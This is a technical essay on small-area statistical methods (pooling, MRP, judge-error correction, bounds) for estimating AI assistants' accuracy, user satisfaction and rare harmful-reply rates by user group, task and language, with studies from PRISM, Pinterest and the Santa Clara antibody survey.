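Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, share information more safely. They use the other cells to learn a curve that converts the judge's grades into expected human grades, then correct the converted grades with the cell's own human grades. They prove that, in large samples, this improves on the version with $\lambda$ only if the curve is not a straight line, because $\lambda$ already accounts for a linear relationship. They used the method to audit whether language models gave substantively different answers about the 2024 American election to users with different stated backgrounds, and it produced narrower intervals when human grades were scarce.

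Kawano and colleagues also correct each cell with its own human grades, sharing only the value of $\lambda$. They pool afterwards.

### Pooling the corrected estimates

The last step is a Fay-Herriot model, which applies the usual shrinkage formula to the corrected estimates instead of the direct ones. The judge's grades make the corrected estimates more precise, and the judge's average for a cell can also serve as a cell-level predictor, which matters most in small cells.

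A second version pools along a hierarchy, as the HiBayES models do. If the cells are types of test question within larger benchmarks, an estimate for algebra questions draws more on results from other mathematics questions than on results from instruction-following questions.

### Thirty-four types of test question

Kawano and colleagues first tested the estimator on 9,324 benchmark questions with known answers, so they needed neither an AI judge nor human graders. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 question types from a sample of 932 questions, or about 27 per type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. In place of a judge's grades, they used the results of a model specialised in mathematics, the results of a small general model, and each question's difficulty, measured by the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered it correctly.

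The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in percentage points as they add each part of the method.

| | Mathematics model | Small general model | Question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooling alone | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Correction, then pooling | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| With a cell-level predictor as well | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| With the hierarchy as well | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

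Pooling alone barely helped, probably because accuracy differs so much between question types. If the standard deviation between types were 20 points (an invented figure), a direct estimate with an error of 8 points would have a weight of 0.86, so pooling would change it little. Most of the improvement came from the older models' results. With question difficulty included, 932 answers gave an error of 5.9 points, almost as low as the 5.6 points from direct estimates with twice as many answers.

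Without $\lambda$, the correction made the estimates worse when the older model was a poor guide. The error rose to about 10.5 points with either single model, well above the error of the direct estimates.

The two single models predicted phi-4's answers to individual questions about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. But the general model's average score for each question type predicted phi-4's accuracy much better than the mathematics specialist's did. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly at following instructions, and the hierarchy made up for much of that unevenness. An AI judge's agreement with people on single conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is for predicting at the cell level.

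### Ratings of real conversations

The second study used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 participants rated the replies of 21 language models from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated its 68,371 ratings as the traffic of one service. They divided the ratings by model and by three types of conversation, which made 63 cells. They sampled 10% of the ratings, about 108 per cell, and used the rest only to calculate the true averages.

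The judge was gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read each conversation and predicted the user's rating. Judging all 68,371 replies cost about six dollars. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings was 0.40 for single replies but 0.93 for cell averages. Some estimators also used "content" variables, namely the reply's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

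| | Validation score | Average width of 95% interval | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 2.90 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Corrected, judge | 2.75 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Corrected, judge and content | 2.39 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Pooled, judge | 2.43 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Pooled, judge and content | 1.09 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Hierarchy, judge | 2.07 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Hierarchy, judge and content | 1.72 | 7.6 | 1.7 |

All figures are in rating points. The first two columns come from a single sample, and the true error is an average over 100 samples. The best estimator cut the error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of cells with the least precise direct estimates, it cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7.

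The judge contributed less to this than the content variables did. Users scored the replies they chose 82 on average and the others 54, while the judge's average scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. Whether the user chose a reply was therefore a strong predictor of the user's score. A service that shows one reply at a time lacks this variable, and the lowest error with the judge alone was 1.9 points.

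The cells with the least precise estimates also had the lowest satisfaction. Cell size may therefore be informative here, as it was for the small hospitals, so good cell-level predictors are important. The selected estimator's intervals contained the true average about 94% of the time, but this figure weights cells by their traffic, so poor coverage in a few small cells would barely affect it.

### Choosing how much to smooth

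Someone monitoring a real service can't calculate the true error, so they need another way to choose between these estimators. Comparing each one with the direct estimates from the same sample would favor estimators that reproduce the sample's noise. Checking only the overall average isn't enough either, because estimates can be right in total while excessive smoothing makes them wrong for individual areas (Dong and Li, 2026, *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*).

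Dong and Li developed their alternative for household surveys and applied it to estimates of female literacy in Zambian provinces and districts. To use it on graded conversations, an analyst randomly splits the human grades in each cell into, say, five parts. The analyst fits an estimator to four parts, compares its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once.

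The held-out estimate is noisy. On PRISM, a direct estimate from the full sample has an error of 2.5 points, so one from a fifth of the sample has an error of almost 6. Even if a pooled estimate is typically 1.5 points from the truth, it will typically be about 6 points from the held-out estimate. An analyst who treated that distance as the pooled estimate's error would overestimate the error by a factor of four.

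The held-out estimates vary from part to part, and Dong and Li use this variation to estimate the noise and subtract it. They also allow for the correlation between each held-out estimate and the estimator fitted to the other parts. But all five parts come from the same sample, whose averages may differ from the true ones by chance, so the score favours too little smoothing. For example, if a cell's true average is 70 but the sampled conversations average 66, the held-out estimates will centre on 66. An estimate of 66 will then score better than a pooled estimate of 69, even though 69 is closer to the true average.

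In squared points, the remaining bias of the score for a cell is

$$d\,(1-2\rho)$$

where $d$ is the variance of the cell's direct estimate and $\rho$ measures how closely the candidate estimate follows the direct one. If the candidate pools direct estimates, $\rho$ is roughly the weight on the cell's own data. The direct estimate itself has $\rho=1$, so its score is too low by $d$. An estimate that ignores the cell's grades has $\rho=0$, and its score is too high by $d$.

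Dong and Li could only bound this bias. On PRISM the bound was so conservative that their procedure did not rank any pair of estimators. Kawano and colleagues instead calculate $\rho$ from each fitted model and subtract the bias. If $d$ is 6, they add 6 to the direct estimate's score and subtract 3.6 from the score of an estimate that gives its own data a weight of 0.2. The calculation assumes that leaving out one part of the sample hardly changes an estimator's average result, and it needs a good estimate of $d$.

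In the sample shown in the table, the corrected score ranked all seven estimators in the right order. Over 100 samples, choosing by this score gave an average error of 1.54 points. Choosing by the uncorrected score worked equally well, with an average error of 1.53, because the extra noise affects all the candidates. However, the uncorrected score's estimate of the chosen estimator's error was four times too high, while the corrected score's was only 7% too high. Splitting the budget into two independent samples, one for fitting and one for checking, overstated the error by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5. The correction therefore matters mainly for deciding whether the estimates are good enough to use or people need to grade more conversations. A score from one sample can still be well off. The best estimator scored 1.09, but its average error was 1.53.

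Dong and Li also warn against a popular test that hides all the data from one area and predicts it from the others. The test measures how well a model extrapolates to an area without data, but the question is usually how much to smooth an area that has some. They show that the test can reverse the correct ranking of models.

### Grading a biased selection

All these results depend on grading a random sample. In practice, human reviewers often see conversations that someone complained about or a filter flagged. Kawano and colleagues imitated this with PRISM by sampling, at almost twice the rate of chosen replies, those that users had rejected. They then analysed the ratings as if the sample were random.

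The estimated average satisfaction was too low, and grading more replies did not reduce the bias. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. The published figures imply that users chose about 39% of replies, which would make the estimated average nearly 4 points too low at any of these sample sizes (calculated here). That is more than the typical error of a direct estimate from a 10% random sample.

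The judge's scores can't fix this bias, because the correction uses the same biased sample. The scores hardly distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones, so correcting with them would remove less than a fifth of the bias, again calculated from the published averages.

The Xbox researchers started with a much more skewed sample and still came close to the election result, because they recorded party identification and past vote and knew how common each was among voters. The same remedy would work in this experiment, because selection depended only on whether the user had chosen the reply. The data record this for every reply, so weighting chosen and rejected replies by their true shares would remove the bias. But Kawano and colleagues designed the selection themselves, whereas an analyst working with flagged conversations seldom knows everything that influenced the flagging. The analyst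 also can't tell from the graded conversations alone whether an adjustment has worked.

MRP with a self-selected sample assumes that graded and ungraded conversations in the same cell are alike. Random sampling instead assumes that every conversation had a known chance of selection and that people graded the ones selected. Pollsters can't meet these conditions when nine in ten people don't answer the telephone. A company with complete logs comes much closer, since its reviewers can grade any conversation in the sample. The argument for random sampling is therefore stronger for AI conversations than for polls. This argument doesn't extend to satisfaction ratings in an ordinary service, where users decide whether to leave a rating. PRISM avoided that problem because its participants rated every reply.

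Flagged conversations can still be useful alongside a random sample. Kawano and colleagues suggest combining the two, as the best methods in the Californian simulation did.

### Rare violations at Pinterest

Correct answers and satisfaction ratings are common outcomes. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more valuable for rare outcomes, because direct estimates of them are less precise, but they did not test this. They model the sampling error of each cell's estimate as normal, an approximation that is worst in the smallest cells.

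The method would work much less well if failures were rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations ended in a harmful reply and people graded the same 6,837 conversations as in the PRISM study. They would find about seven failures, and roughly 57 of the 63 cells would have none. In those cells, the estimated variance of the direct estimate would be zero. In the benchmark study, Kawano and colleagues left out any question type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which excluded fewer than one type per sample on average. With rare failures, the same rule would exclude nine-tenths of the cells. A single failure that the judge missed would also add almost one percentage point to its cell's corrected estimate, when the true rate is 0.1%.

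*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses far more data to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. The company draws a random sample each day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a model's risk score. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items does not bias the result. For three policies, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

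Relying too heavily on the risk score widens the intervals. A violation with a low risk score has a tiny chance of selection and therefore a large weight, so a few such items can dominate the estimate. In a simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the intervals by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy, and people check some of the labels. When violations are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that 1,000 of a million views go to violating content, and that the language model detects 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of harmless content. It will flag about 900 real violations and 999 harmless views, so the measured rate is 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%. With known error rates, the analyst can recover the true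 rate as

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $r$ is the share of violations detected. But measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within about a quarter of its value would take human checks of some 16,000 harmless items (calculated here). Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and monitors the error rates, applying the correction when false alarms become large relative to the measured rate.

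Pinterest estimates violation rates for countries and parts of the site from the same sample, without partial pooling. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues recommend adjusting the sampling, labelling more items or combining a week's data. The company already uses seven-day averages for its alerts. Combining days keeps countries with high violation rates separate from those with low rates, but it can hide a problem that lasts only a day.

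Even a sample this large contains few violations from small groups. A hypothetical country that makes up 1% of a daily sample of 50,000 would have 3,500 labels a week. If 0.1% of views there are violations, a sample based on views alone would contain three or four violations. If using risk scores raised that number tenfold, the sample would contain about 35, enough to estimate a rough weekly rate for the whole country. But a group a tenth of the country's size would still have only three or four.

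## Estimating an AI assistant's overall rate of harmful replies

Pinterest labels enough items a day to estimate its violation rates without MRP. A company that grades fewer conversations, or wants a rate for users unlike the ones it sampled, would have more reason to try the method. A search found no published MRP estimate of how often an AI system causes harm, so the assistant described below and all the figures about it are invented.

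The assistant serves 20 user groups on 50 tasks in 40 languages, which makes 40,000 cells. Its owner grades 200,000 conversations, an average of five per cell. One conversation in 1,000 ends in a harmful reply, so the sample contains about 200 failures, and roughly 39,800 or more cells have none.

If the company drew those conversations at random and wants the rate for the same traffic, it doesn't need MRP. Two hundred failures in 200,000 conversations give a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.086% to 0.114%. A model is useful when the target population differs from the sample, for example when the company expects many new users in India, or when a hospital wants the rate for its own staff.

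### What 200 failures can support

A suitable model has an adjustment for each user group $u$, task $t$ and language $l$, and for each pair of them:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{utl})=\alpha+a^{\text{user}}_u+a^{\text{task}}_t+a^{\text{lang}}_l+a^{\text{user,task}}_{ut}+a^{\text{user,lang}}_{ul}+a^{\text{task,lang}}_{tl}$$

Each set of adjustments has its own standard deviation, as in the election models. When failures are rare, adding to the logit is almost the same as multiplying the rate, so an adjustment of 0.69 about doubles the rate. Without the pair terms, a task and a language that each double the rate would always quadruple it together.

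Every failure belongs to one user group, one task, one language and three pairs, so it helps to estimate six adjustments. If the sample is spread evenly, the 200 failures are divided as follows:

| | Number of adjustments | Average failures for each |
|---|---|---|
| User groups | 20 | 10 |
| Languages | 40 | 5 |
| Tasks | 50 | 4 |
| User group and language | 800 | 0.25 |
| User group and task | 1,000 | 0.2 |
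| Task and language | 2,000 | 0.1 |

The model has no term for single cells, which would average 0.005 failures each.

The gamma prior from the drug tables shows how much these numbers can teach. If true rates typically differ from their predictions by a fraction $\tau$, and a group has $E$ expected failures, the weight on the group's own data is

$$w=\frac{E}{E+1/\tau^2}$$

For a language with 5 expected failures and $\tau=0.5$, the weight is 0.56, so the data and the prediction count about equally. For a task-language pair with 0.1 expected failures and $\tau=0.3$, the weight is 0.009. One failure in such a pair is ten times the expected number but raises the estimated rate by only 8%.

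The data can't show whether the pair terms are needed. If task and language didn't interact, about 10 of the 19,900 possible pairs of failures would fall in the same task-language combination by chance. If the combinations' failure rates typically differed by 30% from what task and language predict separately, the expected number would be about 11. That difference is too small to detect in one sample, so the prior largely determines the estimate of how much the combinations vary.

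Errors in the pair terms matter less for an overall rate than for a single cell, because they mostly cancel out across many pairs. With 2,000 equally common task-language pairs and $\tau=0.3$, ignoring the pair terms would typically change the overall rate by less than 1% of its value. For a hospital that uses the assistant for one task in five languages, the typical change would be about 13%, because only five pairs contribute.

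Real traffic is also much less even than the traffic in the table. A language with 0.1% of the sample would have 200 conversations and 0.2 expected failures, no more than a typical user-task pair has. Its estimate would depend almost entirely on cell-level predictors, such as the assistant's scores on tests in that language, much as the estimate for a small American state depends on its past vote.

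### Reweighting to real traffic

Suppose now that the 200,000 graded conversations come from a test set that is 80% English. The failure rate is 0.05% in English and 0.2% in other languages, so the rate for the test set is

$$0.8\times0.05\%+0.2\times0.2\%=0.08\%$$

If only half of the real traffic is in English, the rate that users experience is

$$0.5\times0.05\%+0.5\times0.2\%=0.125\%$$

The second figure is more than 50% higher than the first, although both describe the same assistant. The test set contains about 160 failures, half of them in English. The second figure is also less precise, because the reweighting raises the standard error from about 0.006 to 0.012 percentage points.

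Two groups with 80 failures each don't need a multilevel model. Estimating rates separately for the other 39 languages is harder, because they average about 1,000 test conversations and two failures each. If most of the non-English traffic is in Hindi and Portuguese, direct estimates would base half of the total on perhaps four failures. Partial pooling makes the estimates for those two languages more stable by using failures in the other languages, provided that the languages are similar after the model accounts for its predictors.

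The company also has to decide whether to weight by conversations or by people. Weighting by conversations gives the share of conversations that end in harm, so someone who has 100 a week counts 100 times as much as someone who has one. Weighting by people gives the rate for an average user, which may be quite different if heavy users ask for different things than light users do.

### Where the weights could come from

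The company can estimate the weights from its own logs. Software can identify the language of each conversation, and a language model can classify its task. Labelling tasks is much cheaper than judging harm reliably, so the company can label far more conversations than it grades. Weights for user groups are harder to estimate, because the company may not know its users' ages or professions. Labelling errors also shift the weights, especially for rare tasks.

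Outsiders depend on what companies publish, and the most detailed figures available here concern Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) gives monthly data separately for app conversations and for requests that software developers send directly to Claude. The report also shows how quickly a target population can change. Personal use made up about 35% of app conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

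If the invented assistant failed in 0.2% of personal conversations and 0.05% of others, those shares would give a rate of about 0.10% on weekdays and 0.125% at weekends. The raw rate would rise by a fifth every Saturday without any change in the assistant, a pattern that fixed weights would remove.

Anthropic also cross-tabulates some characteristics. Its *Data Documentation*, which covers an earlier release, describes a table in which each row gives one figure for a combination of place and category of use. News reports give examples from the 2026 figures. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) reports that schoolwork accounted for 7.7% of conversations in Uruguay, one of 121 countries covered. A report in Malayalam by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam puts India's share of worldwide use at 7.12% and the share of computer and mathematical tasks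 within India at 26.17%, which together imply that Indian conversations about such tasks make up about 1.9% of worldwide use.

That is a joint share, because the second percentage refers to India. Multiplying India's share of use by a worldwide task share can give a very different answer. Madhyamam reports that requests about mathematical theory and computer science are twice as common in India as worldwide, so assuming that country and task are independent would give that cell half its correct weight.

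These figures don't supply the joint distribution of user group, task and language that the invented analysis needs. Country is a poor substitute for language, since people in India may write to an assistant in English, Hindi or Malayalam. Information about users comes from a survey of about 9,700 people, whose answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude. Anthropic warns that the sample, which excluded infrequent users, doesn't represent the general population. The survey does show that user group and task are related. Among respondents in similar occupations, the share of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men.

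Some outsiders have had closer access. In August, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR used one of the company's internal tools to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. A question about task and language together could in principle produce joint weights, although nobody outside the company could check the labels against the conversations.

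The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations with AI systems. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's. Taking population weights from a public dataset would risk a similar mismatch.

Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. This is a sensible precaution, but users who try to defeat the safeguards may cause a large part of the harm, so an outsider estimating the rate of harmful replies lacks one of the most important weights.

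*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats that weight as an assumption. It doesn't use MRP, but it estimates how often an AI system would break its safety rules across a whole population of users, given an assumed share of attackers. The method scores conversations by how closely a safety-judging model's internal representations of them resemble those of known violations. It then estimates a very small probability in steps, such as the chance that a conversation scores in the most suspicious tenth, and the chance that a conversation in that group scores in the group's own most suspicious tenth. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

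The estimated overall rate depends heavily on the assumed share of conversations that involve attackers. For example, suppose attackers obtain a harmful reply in 5% of their conversations and everyone else does in 0.001%. The overall rate is 0.006% if one conversation in 1,000 involves an attacker and 0.051% if one in 100 does. This is poststratification with two cells, and an error in the weight of the smaller cell, attackers, produces nearly the same proportional error in the overall rate.

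### Bounds from separate distributions

An outsider may know what share of conversations concerns each task and what share is in each language, but not the share for each combination of task and language. Suppose that 20% of the hypothetical assistant's conversations are medical and 10% are in Swahili. Medical conversations in Swahili could then make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the total, and would make up 2% if task and language were independent.

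The effect of this gap depends on the failure rates in the four cells:

| | Other tasks | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 0.1% | 1% |

The published distributions allow any overall rate from 0.065%, if nobody asks medical questions in Swahili, to 0.15%, if every Swahili conversation is medical. If language and topic are independent, the rate is 0.082%. The range is this wide even though the example assumes that the failure rate in each cell is known exactly.

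Marbach calculates such bounds for any number of cells by treating the cells' population shares as unknowns that can't be negative and must add up to the published totals. Two *linear programs*, a standard kind of optimisation problem, find the shares that give the lowest and highest overall rates. With separate distributions for user group, task and language, the invented assistant would have 40,000 unknown shares and 108 equations constraining them. Marbach warns that free software may struggle with very large sets of cells, but says that existing uses of MRP rarely involve that many.

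To include the uncertainty about the cell rates, the analyst solves both programs again for every posterior draw. Marbach suggests reporting the average lower and upper bounds, along with the shortest interval that contains both bounds from 95% of the draws. The second interval accounts for uncertainty from both the limited sample and the unknown mix of cells.

Partial information narrows the bounds. A published table of country by task adds equations, and so does knowing that a cell must be empty, for example because the company doesn't offer a certain tool in some languages. An analyst can therefore use the available tables without guessing the missing joint distribution.

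Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census did not record voters' party, but election results gave each party's share in each canton. The bounds were only 1.6 percentage points wide on average. In three of the four referendums, any set of estimates within the bounds would have had a lower mean squared error than ordinary MRP without party in the population weights. A strong predictor can therefore be worth including even when its joint distribution with the other predictors is unknown. In a second example, on same-sex marriage in American state senate districts, the missing variable was age. Age predicted opinion much less well than party did in the referendums, and adding it brought no clear improvement.

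The Swiss bounds were narrow partly because the model had no interactions between party and the census variables. When Marbach added them, the average width rose to 4.6 points. In the invented example, leaving out the task-language term would likewise produce narrower bounds. The model would combine the two doublings and estimate a failure rate of about 0.2% for medical conversations in Swahili, instead of 1%, and the bounds would run from 0.065% to 0.07%.

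Those narrow bounds would be wrong if the true rate is 1%, because the method takes the model's failure rates as given. Since 200 failures give so little information about which pairs of task and language are unusual, an analyst should calculate the bounds under several plausible amounts of interaction. Marbach adds that there is no particular reason to treat the midpoint as the best estimate. For a safety decision, the upper bound may be the most useful figure, since it is the rate for the worst mix of users that the published data allow.

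### Grading errors

The calculations so far assume that every grade is correct. An AI judge could grade all 200,000 conversations cheaply, but its false alarms could outnumber the real failures, as in the Pinterest example. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. With a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is

$$0.9\times0.1\%+0.005\times99.9\%\approx0.59\%$$

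The judge flags 1,179 conversations, of which 180 (15%) are harmful and 999 are not. The measured rate of harmful conversations is almost six times the true rate.

If the company knows both error rates exactly, it can recover the true rate with the correction described for Pinterest, but the false alarms still add noise. For a language with 5,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 30, and the corrected number of failures would be 5 with a standard error of about 6, compared with about 2 under perfect grades. The weight on the language's own data falls from 0.56 to about 0.15, so the estimate depends much more on data from other languages.

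The judge's error rates may also differ between languages. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.5% in English but 1% in other languages, and the analyst uses 0.5% for both. If the true failure rate in the other languages is 0.2%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.76%, and most of that would come from the judge's extra false alarms. Shrinkage wouldn't reduce this error much, because 40,000 non-English conversations would produce about 470 flags, enough to make the difference from English look well established.

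### The Santa Clara antibody study

Researchers faced this problem in April 2020, when they tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed a much smaller share of infected people than other studies had estimated.

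Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data. They used the relation

$$p=\pi\delta+(1-\pi)(1-\gamma)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a person tests positive and $\pi$ is the true infection rate. The *sensitivity* $\delta$ is the share of infected people who test positive, and the *specificity* $\gamma$ is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The false-alarm rate is $1-\gamma$.

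The original estimate relied on tests of 401 samples known to be negative, two of which tested positive. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But two errors in 401 are also compatible with a rate of 1.5%, which would account for all 50 positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter treated both error rates as unknown, and their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from zero to 1.8%. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, almost any share of the positive tests, from none to all, could have been real.

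To address this, the study team increased the number of known negative samples to 3,324, of which 16 tested positive, according to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020). The revised study pooled these samples and estimated an infection rate of 1.2% before demographic weighting, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%. But the samples came from 13 studies whose false-positive rates differed by more than chance could explain, so the false-positive rate in Santa Clara might not have matched their average.

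Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the error rates vary between studies, with partial pooling. With a weak prior on this variation, the interval for the infection rate ran from zero to 16%. The upper limit was high because there were only three studies of sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test missed most infections in Santa Clara. With a stronger prior, under which sensitivity would usually vary by only a few percentage points, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. They argue that any analysis needs an assumption about how much the error rates vary, and that the original analysis made an extreme one by allowing no variation.

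### Joining the correction to MRP

The sample also differed from the county in sex, age, ethnicity and place of residence. These characteristics made 1,856 cells, for only 50 positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter proposed replacing the single infection rate $\pi$ with a multilevel logistic regression. For the invented assistant, the chance that the judge flags a conversation in cell $c$ becomes

$$\Pr(\text{flag})=p_c\,r+(1-p_c)\,f$$

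where $r$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, $f$ is its false-alarm rate, and $p_c$ is the true failure rate from the regression. The analyst estimates all three from the flags and a set of replies with known grades, then poststratifies $p_c$. Doing this in one model carries the doubt about the judge through to the final rate. It also keeps the estimate from falling below zero, which the simple correction allows.

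Gelman and Carpenter ran this joined model only on simulated data, because the individual Santa Clara results were not available. Others have since used it on real data. *Prevalence of antibodies against SARS‐CoV‐2 in the Norwegian population, August 2021* allowed for uncertain error rates and used MRP to adjust for county, age and sex. *Characterisation of infection-induced SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence amongst children and adolescents in North Carolina* did the same with age, sex and race, using a test with a specificity of 99%. The combination is therefore practical, but a false-alarm rate of 1% distorts the estimate far less when many people have antibodies than when one reply in 1,000 is harmful.

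The number of replies people check would limit the precision of the assistant's estimated failure rate more than the 200,000 judged conversations would. If people check 2,000 good replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10, the estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%. The interval for the overall failure rate then runs from zero to about 0.4%. People would have to check about 100,000 good replies to reduce the standard error due to the false-alarm estimate to a quarter of the true failure rate.

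Gelman and Carpenter also suggest retesting positive results, which would help the company much more. Suppose people check all 1,179 flagged conversations and find the 180 that are harmful. That removes the false alarms, leaving only the failures that the judge missed uncertain. If people also check 5,000 random unflagged conversations and find no failures, the overall rate is probably between about 0.08% and 0.16%. Using the same number of checks, about 6,200, on known good replies would leave an interval from zero to about 0.3%.

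The confirmed failures also restore most of the information about each language. With 4.5 confirmed failures expected in a language instead of 5, the weight on that language's own data rises back to 0.53. Unflagged failures could still cluster in languages the judge understands poorly, and 5,000 checks spread over 40 languages would probably miss them.

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a reply is harmful. When the reference standard is also sometimes wrong, a study measures only how often the test agrees with it, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains. The flagged good replies are likely to be borderline cases, so people may misjudge them more often than ordinary ones. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 999 false alarms, the count would rise from 180 to 230 and the estimated failure rate from 0.1% to almost 0.13%. The paper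 calculates bounds on a medical test's error rates, and then on the share of people who are ill. A company could do the same with its graders, using their disagreements with each other to judge how wide the bounds should be.

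## A dangerous cell that pooling hides, and how to find it

An analyst can estimate the invented assistant's overall failure rate well and still miss a small group of users whom the assistant harms far more often than others. Suppose new users asking medical questions in Swahili make up one cell, and 2% of their conversations end in a harmful reply, 20 times the overall rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the company has graded 150 of these conversations and found three failures.

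### Three failures in 150 conversations

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every cell has the same gamma prior, with parameters 2 and 2,000, in place of the regression. This prior has a mean of 2 / 2,000, or 0.1%, and is equivalent to observing two failures in 2,000 conversations. The posterior mean for this cell is therefore (2 + 3) / (2,000 + 150), or 0.23%, less than an eighth of the true rate. The direct estimate of 2% equals the true rate, but it gets a weight of only 150 / 2,150, or 0.07.

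The posterior's uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either, because it puts the probability of a failure rate above 1% at about 5 in a million. The prior had almost ruled out such a rate before anyone graded a conversation. It implies that about four cells in 100 million exceed 1%, and the assistant has only 40,000 cells. Three failures are surprising when the prior predicts 0.15, but under this prior bad luck is still far more plausible than a failure rate of 2%.

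The overall failure rate is too imprecise to reveal the problem. If the cell is 0.1% of traffic and has a 2% failure rate, it adds 0.002 percentage points to the total, but the standard error of the overall rate from 200,000 graded conversations is about 0.007 points. The error is still large for users in this cell. In every million conversations, 1,000 belong to the cell and 20 of those end in harm, while the pooled estimate predicts two or three.

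### No failures in 150 conversations

A second cell also has 150 graded conversations, but none of them failed. The pooled 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.22%. The bound from the cell's own data is much higher, about 2%, because a cell with a true rate of 2% has a 5% chance of producing no failures in 150 conversations. With a true rate of 1%, the chance is 22%.

The prior alone gives an upper bound of 0.24%. The 150 clean conversations lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points, so the low bound comes almost entirely from other cells. Someone who reads "at most 0.22%" next to "150 conversations graded" could easily assume that the grading established the bound. Without data from other cells, establishing it would take about 1,360 conversations with no failures.

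Published safety tests also report zero failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test of an OpenAI model that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 0.11% (calculated here).

### Estimating every cell and finding the worst one

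If the prior is right, posterior means have the smallest possible average squared error, but as with the AI test scores, a low average can hide one very large error. For the invented assistant, true rates in ordinary cells typically lie 0.07 points from the mean, and most cells have too little data for an estimate much better than the mean itself, so a typical error is about 0.07 points. The error for the dangerous cell is 1.8 points, 25 times as large, but it raises the average squared error across 40,000 cells by less than 2%.

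If missing a dangerous cell is 50 times as bad as investigating a harmless one, any cell with more than about a 2% probability of being dangerous is worth investigating. The posterior mean of a cell's failure rate doesn't give that probability.

Posterior means are also less spread out than the true rates. The variance of the true rates is the sum of two parts, the variance of the posterior means and the average variance that remains within each posterior. The posterior means have only the first part. When every cell has the same amount of data, this gives

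$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{posterior means}) = w\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{true rates})$$

where $w$ is the weight on a cell's own data. With 150 conversations per cell, $w$ is 0.07 and the posterior means have about a quarter of the standard deviation of the true rates. Under the gamma prior, 1.7% of cells have a true failure rate above 0.3%, but only about one cell in 100,000 would have a posterior mean that high. A company that counted the cells with estimates above 0.3% would probably find none, even if the prior were exactly right.

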